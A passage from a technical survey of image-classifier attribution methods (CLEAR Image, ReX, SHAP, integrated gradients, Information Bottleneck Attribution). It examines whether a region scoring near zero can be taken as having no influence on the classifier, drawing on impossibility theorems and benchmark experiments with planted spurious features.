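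White and colleagues say that segment 9 guarantees the result whatever happens to the other segments. This is true only if no other segment has a strongly negative weight, since a weight of −2.3 would lower t to 4.5. They also infer sufficiency from the regression, whose accuracy they measure on counterfactual images, not on healthy images with a single diseased segment. Running the classifier on such healthy images would check the result directly and would take one run per segment.

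CLEAR Image was first tested on artificial pictures with a known rule. A picture counts as diseased if its large ellipse contains a square and the picture also has either a triangle or a small ellipse with a thin outline. When a picture has all three features, only one of the last two is needed. In the reported example, the regression recovered this rule, with t exceeding 4.6 only when the picture had the square and at least one of the other two features. Covering only the triangle would have suggested that it did not matter.

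The second experiment used chest X-rays with and without pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. For 95 test images, White and colleagues counted how many segments had to change before the label became healthy:

| Segments that had to change | Share of X-rays |
|---|---|
| one | 17% |
| two | 30% |
| three | 24% |
| four | 24% |
| no counterfactual with four or fewer | 5% |

Someone who swapped one segment at a time and recorded only the label would have seen no change in 83% of these X-rays. The separate test for redundant evidence found two or more segments that were each sufficient on their own in 17% of them. On a metric that checks whether the strongest parts of a map fall on the relevant features, CLEAR Image outperformed methods such as LIME by an average of 31% on the artificial pictures and 27% on the X-rays. The metric doesn't test whether the other regions lack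 influence.

The limit of four segments allows only 793 of the 4,095 possible combinations of swaps in an image with 12 segments. The random swaps add some larger combinations, but by default the redundancy test reports only segments that are sufficient alone. If segments 1 and 2 were sufficient as a pair, and so were 3 and 4, the report would not list either pair. The settings for the X-ray experiment also allow at most six segments in the regression, so the equation omits the others, as LIME's short explanations do.

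The shares in the table also depend partly on how the software draws the segments. When no single segment flips the label, CLEAR Image enlarges the finer segments and tries again, until one flips it or the number of segments reaches a minimum. A larger segment can contain two pieces of redundant evidence, which hides the redundancy.

The difference mask shows where the generator changed the image, but the classifier may respond to something else. White and colleagues warn that segments critical to the classification "can often be absent from the mask". In one X-ray, the mask marked four segments, but swapping showed that two of them were irrelevant. CLEAR Image adds segments where the difference is weaker, but swapping a segment for a near-copy will rarely change the output.

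Finally, CLEAR Image uses only one contrast image for each X-ray. The generator altered the whole X-ray, so White and colleagues kept its changes inside the lungs and restored the original pixels everywhere else. They consider this an advantage because it focuses the explanation on the relevant parts. But it assumes that nothing outside the lungs matters, which is what someone checking a watermark there needs to test. The watermark is identical in both images, so no swap can change it, and CLEAR Image would find no influence even if the classifier relied on it heavily.

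### Several sufficient sets in one photograph

Redundant evidence also occurs in everyday photographs. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ReX, a tool that looks for a smallest set of pixels that preserves the label when every other pixel is set to a fixed masking value. The sets ReX found covered 3% to 5% of the image on average. Finding the true minimum is computationally intractable, so ReX returns an approximation.

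*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) summarises ReX, which starts with four blocks and subdivides the important ones, like Chockler, Kroening and Sun's earlier method. By default, ReX does this 20 times with different random splits, so one unlucky split is less likely to determine the result. It then ranks the pixels by responsibility and adds them to a blank image, highest first, until the original label returns. A pixel ranked just below the last one added is left out, though it may have almost as much influence.

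Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, extended the search with a tool called MULTEX, which finds several sufficient sets in the same image. One network labelled a photograph of a tennis player "tennis racket". Two sets that included part of the racket each preserved the label with a confidence of about 0.23, and a third set, which showed part of the player's shorts, preserved it with a confidence of 0.25. A method that reported only one of the racket sets would omit the shorts, although they are sufficient for the same label.

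The number of sets depends on what counts as sufficient. An older tool, SAG, accepts any combination of patches that keeps the class probability above a chosen threshold, and can return thousands of sets for one image. MULTEX requires the class to rank first. Even with this stricter rule, an image can have exponentially many sufficient sets, and finding another one is no easier in the worst case than finding the first. A region that appears in none of the sets MULTEX has found may still belong to one it missed.

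### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification*, which they later retitled *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, separate several properties that a smallest set can have. Each one allows a different conclusion about the pixels outside the set:

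| Type of set | Defining property | What follows for the pixels outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient under one mask | It preserves the label with all other pixels masked. | Masking all of them together does not change the label. Masking only some of them might. |
| Sufficient under every mask | It preserves the label whichever other pixels are masked. | Masking any combination of them does not change the label. |
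| Necessary | Masking it changes the label while all other pixels are visible. | On their own, they do not produce the label. Nothing follows about masking them. |
| Complete | It is both sufficient and necessary. | Masking all of them together does not change the label, and on their own they do not produce it. |
| Complete at full confidence | It also reproduces the original confidence. | Masking all of them together changes neither the label nor the confidence. |

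Revealing more of an image can change a classifier's prediction, so pixels that are sufficient for a label under one mask may not be sufficient under every mask. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example, adding a few pixels changes the label (10 pixels according to the caption, 20 according to the text). If revealing more pixels could never remove the label, sufficiency under one mask would imply sufficiency under every mask, but image classifiers don't generally have this property.

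Kelly and Chockler also prove that a necessary set must share at least one pixel with every set that is sufficient under every mask. If the two shared no pixels, one could show the sufficient set while masking the necessary one, and the label would have to both stay the same and change. In the example with the mark in A or B, each region is sufficient, so the necessary set must include both. This makes necessary sets useful for finding redundant evidence.

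Complete sets can still leave out a region that matters. Suppose a classifier gives a label if regions A and B both have a mark, or if C and D both do. In this image, all four have it. A, B and C form a smallest complete set, because A and B are sufficient and masking all three leaves only D, which is not enough. The set leaves out D, but C and D are also sufficient, and once A is masked, masking D changes the label.

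The proofs treat each pixel as having two possible states, original or masked. Kelly and Chockler show that, in this two-state model, sets sufficient under every mask match the sufficient sets of logic-based work. The match does not extend to the case where the other pixels can take any value. The experiments always used a masking value of 0, applied after image preprocessing, so the sets they found support no claim about other replacement values.

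Confidence can also change greatly while the label stays the same. Kelly and Chockler call pixels "adjustment pixels" if they belong to neither the sufficient nor the necessary part but are needed to reproduce the original confidence. One network labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. A small sufficient set preserved the label with a confidence of only 0.04. A larger set, both sufficient and necessary, raised this to 0.757, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". Adding the adjustment pixels lowered the confidence back to 0.6, although the network also labelled those pixels "washbasin" on their own. The complete set, including the adjustment pixels, covered 82% of the image.

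The difference in size is generally large. Kelly and Chockler measured sufficient sets of about 4% of the image and sets complete at full confidence of about 53%. Roughly half the image was therefore outside the smallest sufficient set but inside the set that reproduced the confidence. Their algorithm searches for adjustment pixels from the lowest responsibility ranking upwards, so even pixels with low responsibility can help change the confidence.

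The remaining 47% or so changed neither the label nor the confidence when masked together. This is stronger evidence of no influence than an unchanged label alone, but effects within that part may cancel. If one region raises the confidence by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, masking both leaves the confidence the same. The algorithm stops once the confidence matches the original to four decimal places, and cancelling effects can produce such a match.

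### Smallest sets across models

Kelly and colleagues used ReX to compare 15 networks from five families on 1,000 ImageNet images. The average size of the sufficient set varied widely:

| Family | Average share of the image |
|---|---|
| ConvNext | 5.0–8.1% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% |

The sets were also in different places. For the best network of each family, Kelly and colleagues measured the overlap on a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets). Each pair of networks averaged between 0.14 and 0.30. In a photograph of a seashell, most of the networks' sets lay near the top of the shell, but a ResNet's was in a completely different area. A region that one network's explanation leaves out can be all that another network needs, so a pale region on one network's map is not evidence about another.

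When a network misclassified an image, the sufficient set covered about 2.6 percentage points more of the image. Kelly and colleagues suggest using the size of the set as an extra check on a prediction, but acknowledge that such a small difference may have limited practical value.

They also conclude that large networks "tend to utilize very little of the available input", citing the 5.4% average of the largest EVA network. This conclusion goes further than the measurements allow. A small sufficient set shows how little of the image the network needs to produce the label, but the network may use much more when the whole image is visible. Kelly and colleagues say they don't claim the set is the only relevant information, and they studied only the highest-ranked set in each image.

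The sizes may also partly reflect the masking value. Nearly all the images ReX creates look unlike the training images, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that networks with large sets, such as Inception, may perform less well on them. They add that different networks may be sensitive to different masking values or kinds of blur. Repeating the comparison with several masking values and blurs would show how much of the gap between 5% and 25% comes from the masking.

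## Near-zero scores from SHAP and integrated gradients

A search for the smallest sufficient set leaves out any region that other regions make redundant. SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used attribution methods, instead divide the score among all the regions, so redundant regions each get a share. Both methods satisfy mathematical conditions that make their scores look trustworthy, but a score near zero does not prove that the classifier ignores a region. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for classifiers as flexible as neural networks, inferring this from the score can be no more reliable than guessing.

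### How the two methods divide the score

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Start with a baseline image, reveal the regions of the original one at a time in random order, and record how much the score changes when each region appears. A region's SHAP value is its average change over all orders and all baseline images. For region j out of d regions, and a single baseline image, this is

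SHAP(j) = Σ q(S) × [f(S and j) − f(S)], summed over all sets S of other regions.

Here f(S) is the score when the regions in S show their original content and everything else shows the baseline. The weight q(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! is the share of orderings of the regions in which exactly those in S come before j.

The earlier classifier gives a score of 0.95 if region A or region B carries a mark and 0.05 otherwise. Suppose both carry marks and the baseline is plain grey. In half of the orders in which the regions can be added to the baseline, A comes before B and raises the score by 0.90. In the other half, B has already raised it, and A adds nothing. SHAP therefore gives A and B 0.45 each, and C gets 0. Covering one region at a time gave all three zero.

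SHAP also handles heavy redundancy better than uniformly random masks do. Such masks almost always missed the twenty marked regions in the earlier example, but each of those regions comes first among the twenty in 1/20 of SHAP's random orders. If the image has 50 regions, 80 random orders take about 4,000 runs of the classifier, and each marked region comes first an average of four times.

Integrated gradients, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), works on pixels and needs access to the network's internals. The software moves in a straight line from a baseline image b to the original x. At each point it computes the gradient for pixel j, which is how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. The attribution score is

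IG(j) = (x_j − b_j) × (average gradient for pixel j along the line).

SHAP and integrated gradients share two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attribution scores add up to the original score minus the average score of the baseline images. In the example, 0.45 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.95 − 0.05. Linearity applies when the classifier is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Each feature's attribution then depends only on that feature's function, value and baseline values.

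Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference from the baseline, so dividing the image more finely makes each region's score smaller. The twenty marked regions share 0.90, so each gets 0.045. A user who ignores every score below 0.05 would discard all twenty, although together they account for all of that difference.

### What a score of zero supports

If a region has no influence in any context, both methods give it exactly zero, because every difference in the SHAP sum and every gradient along the line is zero. An exactly computed non-zero score therefore shows that the region influences the output in some context, but not necessarily in the present one. For example, A gets 0.45 even though replacing A never changes the output while B carries its mark.

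A zero score does not imply no influence, even for very simple functions. Suppose a model has one input and computes f(x) = x, the input is x = 0, and the baseline is uniform on −1 to 1. The average baseline output is 0, so by completeness the SHAP value is 0 − 0 = 0, even though any change in x changes the output by the same amount.

With linear classifiers, SHAP has the same problem as grey patches. A pixel's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the baseline average, so a pixel of average brightness gets zero. Integrated gradients gives zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, whatever the classifier, because the method multiplies by x_j − b_j, which is zero. The baseline is often a black image, in which case every black pixel in a radiograph scores zero.

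Effects in different contexts can also cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied whether dropping an eligibility criterion from a cancer drug trial would change the hazard ratio, a measure of the drug's effect on survival. Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to identify criteria that "had no effect" on the hazard ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one criterion raises the hazard ratio by 0.1 in a trial without a second criterion and lowers it by 0.1 in a trial with it. The Shapley value averages these effects over the two orders in which the criteria can be added, so it is zero. Dropping the first criterion would still change the hazard ratio by 0.1 in either trial.

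A SHAP value of zero for a region indicates that replacing its baseline content with the original content leaves the score unchanged on average, across all the baseline images and all the orders of revealing the regions. It does not establish what a particular replacement would do in the image at hand.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution score as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the model responds when one feature moves by up to a distance δ from its current value while the other features stay fixed. This is a version of "no influence in this context" limited to nearby contents. The null hypothesis describes one possible response, such as a flat output, and the alternative describes another, such as a rising output. The user sees only the attribution scores for the example and applies some rule to them, such as "reject the null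 hypothesis if the score's absolute value is above 0.01".

Two probabilities measure how well each rule performs. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case values over all the models that the user has not ruled out. Ignoring the scores and rejecting the null hypothesis with a fixed probability, such as one half, gives a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1.

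The theorem has two assumptions:

- The feature can take values beyond the distance δ on both sides, and the baseline puts some probability on such values nearby.
- The set of possible models includes those that behave in the specified way near the example and are piecewise linear further out.

The first assumption excludes a pixel that equals the corresponding pixel in a single baseline image, but its attribution is always zero and so carries no information. The second assumption is mild for neural networks, because a network with the common ReLU activation is a piecewise linear function, and a large enough one can reproduce any such function exactly.

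Under these assumptions, for any method that is complete and linear and any rule for reading its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

No rule is therefore guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem covers one feature at a time, but an appendix extends it to groups of features, such as the pixels in an image region. The extension needs a richer set of models, with up to 2^k linear pieces for a group of k features.

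The proof rests on the fact that the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood the user is asking about. One can keep the model's behaviour near the example fixed and bend it further away. Bending it changes the average baseline output and so, by completeness, the attribution. By choosing the slope of the distant part, one can obtain any attribution value at all. Four functions of a single input show how this works, again with x = 0, a baseline uniform on −1 to 1, and δ = 0.2:

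| Function | Largest change when x moves by up to 0.2 | SHAP value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| x everywhere | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 up to x = 0.2, then falling with slope 6.25 | 0 | 1 |
| x up to x = 0.2, then falling with slope 5.25 | 0.2 | 1 |

A SHAP value of 0 can occur with either a flat or a rising response, and so can a value of 1. The rule "reject above 0.01" therefore wrongly rejects the null hypothesis when the response is flat but the value is 1, and wrongly keeps it when the response is rising but the value is 0. Its worst-case sensitivity and specificity are both zero, compared with 0.5 each for a coin toss.

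Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The null hypothesis is that the output does not change as the feature rises by up to δ, and the alternative is that it changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. (Their printed formula bounds the output itself, which is equivalent after subtracting the original output.) ε works like a tolerance, except that a change between zero and ε falls under neither hypothesis. The theorem holds for any pair of responses, including this one, so a watermark pixel's SHAP value cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing.

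### Experiments with trained networks

A worst-case theorem doesn't show whether training ever produces such functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. Five were tabular, on subjects such as wine and credit approval, and three were image collections (handwritten digits, items of clothing and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and examined 20 test examples per network. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels per example.

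To determine whether the network responds to a feature, they made 20 copies of the example and moved the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They counted the network as responding if its output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried 40 thresholds for the size of the attribution score and recorded how well each one separated the features the network responds to from the rest.

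SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The other methods, including the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), did no better on the image data. On some of the tabular datasets, those three did much better than guessing. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum.

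This evidence is weaker for image regions than it first appears. Moving a single pixel by a tenth of its range has little effect on most image classifiers, so the test separates very small responses from slightly larger ones. The true answer is also relative, because it depends on a comparison with 80% of other cases, so a pixel in the "insensitive" group may still affect the output. The software approximated SHAP for images by blocking out groups of pixels, so a pixel's score partly reflects its neighbours and would match a test of that pixel alone less closely. The results do show that users should not read a pixel's score as its local effect, but they don't measure how often a whole watermark that the classifier relies on would score near zero.

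### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient and the sliding grey patch. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly identifies whether a model responds to a small enough change in a feature. How small depends on the model, however, and a zero gradient is no evidence about the effect of replacing a region entirely. In the third row of the table, the gradient at x = 0 is zero, but the output falls by 5 when x moves to 1.

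Restricting the models can also make the inference valid. Bilodeau and colleagues note that every method they tested recovers a linear model's response exactly. However, f(x) = x is linear and still got a SHAP value of zero. Dividing the SHAP value by the difference between the feature and its baseline average gives the weight, but only if that difference isn't zero. Limiting only how steep the model can be does not help, because the construction in the proof also works with functions of limited slope.

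The theorem also assumes that the user looks at the scores for only one example. A user who also computed the SHAP value of f(x) = x at 0.1 would get 0.1 instead of 0 and could see that the output had changed. But because of completeness, this comparison gives the same information as running the model on both inputs and subtracting the outputs, so the attribution method adds nothing.

SHAP has two versions. The theorem covers the common one, which draws baseline content without regard to the visible regions. Lundberg and Lee's original version draws content likely to occur next to the visible regions. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for it but leave the proof to future work. They also cite earlier research showing that this version can give a large score to a feature the model ignores completely.

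Finally, the worst case may be rare. To address this, they consider the functions ax^n − x for a fixed power n of at least 2, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and x = 1. For suitable baselines, the attribution has the wrong sign for more than a quarter of these functions. Some functions in the same family also have near-zero attributions despite a steep slope. Let n be 2 and let the baseline be −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The attribution is then 0.36a − 1, while the slope of the function at x = 1 is 2a − 1. The attribution is within 0.1 of zero only when a is between 2.5 and 3.06, which puts the slope between 4 and 5.1. Only about one function in 200 gets such a score, but all of those functions respond strongly to x.

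This doesn't establish what happens on average for large networks trained on photographs or radiographs. A user could justify inferring from a near-zero score that a region has no influence with evidence that the inference works for a particular kind of network and region, but the mathematical properties of SHAP and integrated gradients don't provide that evidence.

### Asking the classifier directly

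The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is simple: put many random contents into the region, run the classifier on each, and conclude that the region matters if any output changes. A classifier that ignores the region never produces a change, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity depends on how quickly the output can change. If L is the largest possible change in output per unit of change in the pixels, they give the sensitivity for k pixels and n runs as

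1 − (1 − (2ε / (Lδ))^k)^n.

In their example, a watermark covers ten pixels, L is 1, and the user wants to detect a change in output of at least 1% when the pixels change by up to 5%. They estimate that a sensitivity of over 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs; the formula gives about 22,000. Five runs are enough for a single pixel, but 20 pixels require about 210 million. They also prove that, unless the user knows more about the model, the worst-case number of runs must grow exponentially with the number of pixels, whatever contents the user chooses to test.

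Even these figures are optimistic. The proof assumes that the region contents that reveal the effect lie well inside the tested range. If the output changes only when all ten pixels are near the top of that range, these contents make up a much smaller share of the possibilities, and the test needs about 22 million runs. The tested range also covers only 5% of possible pixel values. Another hospital's marker might turn black pixels white, and extending the test to all possible values would multiply the original figure by 20^10, or about 10 trillion.

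Repeated queries still have an advantage over a SHAP value near zero, because the user knows which contents the test covered and what the outputs were. An auditor can also use plausible contents, such as markers from other hospitals, instead of uniform noise, but then loses the guarantee over all contents.

### Networks that rely on a known region

Measuring how often attribution methods miss an influential region requires networks whose influential regions are already known. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) built such networks using photographs of similar bird species.

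The labels were assigned at random, so the birds no longer predicted them. An artefact such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue was then added to the images in one class. A network can do better than chance on these images only by using the artefact. Of 100 networks, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%.

For those networks, nearly all the attribution should fall on the area where the artefact appears or could appear. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, but when that area covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it only 69% of the attribution on average, compared with 40% for a map with no information. The results also varied with the type of artefact, and SHAP gave faint watermarks a smaller share than obvious ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that people most need the method's help with the faint ones.

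The clearest sign of missed influence came from the images without a watermark. A network that has learned to detect the watermark labels these images negative because the watermark is absent. The empty corner therefore influences the label, because adding a watermark there would change it. The maps often showed this influence less well than the influence of a watermark that was present. SHAP with a plain grey baseline misses it, as the earlier grey masks did, because every region gets a score of zero if neither A nor B carries the watermark.

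Planting an artefact doesn't guarantee that the network uses all of it. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on images with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A low score for the centre would have been correct, but a benchmark that expected a high score would have counted it as an error. *AttributionLab* therefore argues for designing the network as well as the data.

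In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and cut the connections between three of the cells and the output under study, so that those three could not influence it. Integrated gradients gave the disconnected cells no attribution, and the sliding patch also did well. RISE, with 1,000 random masks, produced noisy maps for about half of the images. Grad-CAM, which builds its map from activity in a late layer of the network, highlighted a disconnected cell if it showed the same class as the connected one. An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), also tested networks in which the cells were only partly disconnected. In those networks, attribution outside the connected cell was limited to a narrow strip along its border.

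Integrated gradients was bound to pass this test, because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of zero. The test only checks whether regions without influence score zero, so passing it does not show that a region scoring zero lacks influence. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge the scores inside the connected cell. They did not test SHAP.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment closest to the hospital watermark case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of a single class as a spurious signal. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the label switched to the class trained with that signal. They classed a network as relying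 on the signal if more than 85% of labels switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

They then compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the signal, using a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and anything above 0.75 is high. For integrated gradients, the averages were:

| Network and image | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photographs |
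|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag, tag present | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Does not rely on the tag, tag present | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Relies on the blur, blur present | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The low values for blur suggest that a map can largely miss a signal that decides the label. The black baseline is unlikely to be the main cause, because the plain gradient has no baseline and scored just as low. It could explain part of the result for X-rays, where much of the background is dark. The size of the gap is uncertain, because another appendix table gives 0.49 for blur on the hand X-rays under what appears to be the same measure.

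The first two rows show the opposite problem. On the dog photographs, the maps resembled the ideal map almost equally whether or not the network relied on the tag. A tag that is bright in the map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, much as in the pet photographs of Clark and colleagues.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. None of the explanations led participants to reject the faulty networks conclusively without a hint about the planted signal. When participants had a hint, only a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance did so. The study included SmoothGrad but neither SHAP nor integrated gradients. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even when the user does not know the signal beforehand.

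These experiments measure shares of attribution or the similarity of maps, not the rate at which influential regions score near zero. An auditor can estimate that rate for a particular case. Before analysing the real model, Zhou and colleagues recommend training networks that are certain to use a known feature and checking whether the chosen method highlights it. For a hospital watermark, the auditor would train several networks that depend on a similar mark, confirm the dependence by adding and removing the mark, and count how often the mark's score falls below the threshold for "near zero".

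## Noise inside the network and the claim that zero-scored regions are not necessary

SHAP and integrated gradients offer no guarantee about a region that scores near zero, but Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA) does. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) add noise partway through a classifier and search for a noise pattern that blocks as much information as possible while keeping the class score high. They guarantee that a region with a score of zero is not necessary for the prediction. This is weaker than a claim of no influence, and it applies to activity inside the network, which does not correspond exactly to regions of the image.

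### How the bottleneck works

A convolutional network turns an image into a series of feature maps. Each feature map is a grid with a list of numbers, called channels, at every location. Schulz and colleagues tested IBA on two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. At the layers they chose, the feature map of a 224 by 224 pixel image is a grid of 28 by 28 locations with 512 channels each.

IBA replaces each number R in the feature map with

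Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise and λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the number passes unchanged. If λ is 0, only noise passes. The noise has the mean μ and variance σ² that Schulz and colleagues measured for that feature, so the later layers receive values of a familiar size.

The software then searches for the values of λ that minimise

−log(probability of the class) + β × (information passed),

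where β sets the price of information. It starts with λ at about 0.993 everywhere, which blocks almost nothing, and adjusts λ in ten steps, using ten draws of noise at each step. To make the heat map, it adds up the information over the channels at each location and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. In one photograph, monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received close to zero.

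Schulz and colleagues call this version the Per-Sample Bottleneck because it fits λ to each image separately. Their Readout Bottleneck instead trains a second network to predict λ, which makes each heat map faster to produce.

### Why a zero carries a guarantee

The "information passed" is the mutual information between R and Z, which measures how much Z reveals about R. Calculating it exactly would require the distribution of Z over all possible feature maps. Schulz and colleagues use a simpler distribution, Q, in which every number is independent and normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². This gives

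average of KL(Z given R ‖ Q) = I(R; Z) + KL(Z ‖ Q).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. I(R; Z) is the true mutual information. IBA uses the left-hand side, which is therefore an upper bound on I(R; Z) and may overstate the information. If it is zero, the true information is zero too.

For one number in one image, the score works out as

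[−ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² − 1)/2 + λ²d²/2] / ln 2 bits,

where d is the distance between R and μ in standard deviations. This is zero only when λ is zero. Even a number exactly equal to the average scores 0.46 bits if λ is 0.5. Grey patches and integrated gradients, by contrast, always give zero to a pixel that matches the replacement or baseline.

When λ is exactly zero, the guarantee follows almost without the bound, since pure noise contains no trace of R. But the formula for λ never gives exactly zero, so scores in real heat maps can get close to zero but never reach it. Ten steps can bring λ down to roughly 0.007. If all 512 channels at a location reached that value, the location would score only about 0.05 bits for typical activations.

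Locations with larger values of λ can also look pale. If λ were 0.1 in all 512 channels, the location would score about 11 bits. That is 0.18 bits per pixel over the 64 pixels it represents, which is faint beside a maximum of 3. Identifying one of 1,000 classes takes only about 10 bits, so the score alone would not rule out that this location could determine the label, although the true information may be much lower than the score. The abstract of *Restricting the Flow* extends the guarantee to regions "scored close to zero", but the derivation covers only a score of exactly zero.

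### What the guarantee leaves open

Schulz and colleagues state the limit of the guarantee directly after the derivation: "Information from this area might still be used when no noise is added." A score of zero means that the classifier can reach the prediction without the area's information, but it may still use that information when it is available.

The noise varies from draw to draw, unlike a single grey patch. It also masks all the zero-scored locations at once, so the guarantee covers them as a group. But independent noise is very unlikely to reproduce the activity that another hospital's marker would cause.

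The guarantee also depends on the prediction surviving the noise. Schulz and colleagues measured how often ResNet-50 named the correct class at different values of β, where k is the number of values in the feature map:

| β | Per-Sample Bottleneck | Readout Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| no bottleneck | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 0.1/k | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 100% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

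With the Per-Sample Bottleneck at 100/k, the network no longer predicts the correct class for most images, so a zero in those images does not show that the region is unnecessary. At 1,000/k and above, the bottleneck discards all information, so the map is uniform and the probability of the correct class is zero. The Readout Bottleneck already reduces accuracy at 10/k, the value Schulz and colleagues use for it. An auditor should therefore check the class probability with the noise added before concluding that a pale region is unnecessary.

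The Per-Sample Bottleneck raises accuracy at 10/k because its search is given the correct class and can suppress evidence against it. For at least 22% of the images, the noise changed a wrong label into the right one. The suppressed activity had therefore influenced the output, even though it was not necessary for the correct class. Some of that activity may have come from locations that were only partly silenced, so the 22% figure doesn't measure how often zero-scored locations have influence.

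A region can also score zero because its evidence is redundant. In the earlier example, regions A and B both carry a mark, and either one is enough for the score of 0.95. Suppose each region has its own location in the feature map. Keeping both locations gives a class loss of −ln 0.95, or 0.05. Silencing B leaves this loss unchanged and reduces the information passed, so it improves the objective for any positive β. Silencing A as well would lower the score to 0.05 and raise the loss to 3.0. The finished map can therefore show A in a strong colour and give B the same zero as C, although B alone would produce the 0.95 score.

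The search could also keep B and silence A. In a real network that adds up faint evidence from several places, the search might keep part of each. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the Per-Sample Bottleneck may discard some of the evidence when an image shows several objects of the same class, and that its maps vary slightly between runs. If the network responds slightly more strongly to A, repeating the search might not reveal B. A more direct check is to silence A permanently and search again. If the class score recovers, other evidence, such as B, was sufficient.

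### What the benchmarks test

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines, including occlusion, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They used three metrics on two networks, and IBA outperformed every baseline in five of the six combinations. Two of the metrics gave these results for the Per-Sample Bottleneck at 10/k:

| Test | ResNet-50, IBA | ResNet-50, best baseline | VGG-16, IBA | VGG-16, best baseline |
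|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation, 8-by-8 tiles | 0.572 | 0.565 | 0.582 | 0.555 |
| Degradation, 14-by-14 tiles | 0.571 | 0.577 | 0.585 | 0.576 |
| Top-scoring pixels inside the object's box | 0.620 | 0.468 | 0.593 | 0.441 |

IBA's lead is clearest on the box test, but that test uses only the highest-scoring pixels. The remaining metric, Sensitivity-n, hides random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the class score with the total attribution of the hidden pixels. These sets mix high and low scores, so the metric provides little evidence about the pale regions on their own.

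The degradation test provides some evidence about whether low-scoring regions are necessary. Like Pihlgren and Främling's quality metric, it covers the image in both orders, from the highest score to the lowest and the reverse. It covers one tile at a time with a constant value and measures the area between the two resulting class-score curves. If the class score stays high while the lowest-scoring tiles are covered, those tiles were not necessary under that replacement. However, the area depends on both curves, so a method can also do well by finding tiles whose removal lowers the class score sharply.

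In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the two directions separately. They tested vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention. They replaced 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels in 6,000 images and averaged the results. On one network, ViT-B/16, IBA scored 68.8 when the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first (higher is better), the best result among the older methods. It scored 21.0 when the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first (lower is better), and four of the five other older methods did better. IBA was better at finding pixels the network could do without than at finding those it needed most. This supports reading its pale regions as "not necessary" on average, but removing the lowest-ranked pixels together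 cannot reveal redundant evidence such as B.

### From a location in the network to a region of the image

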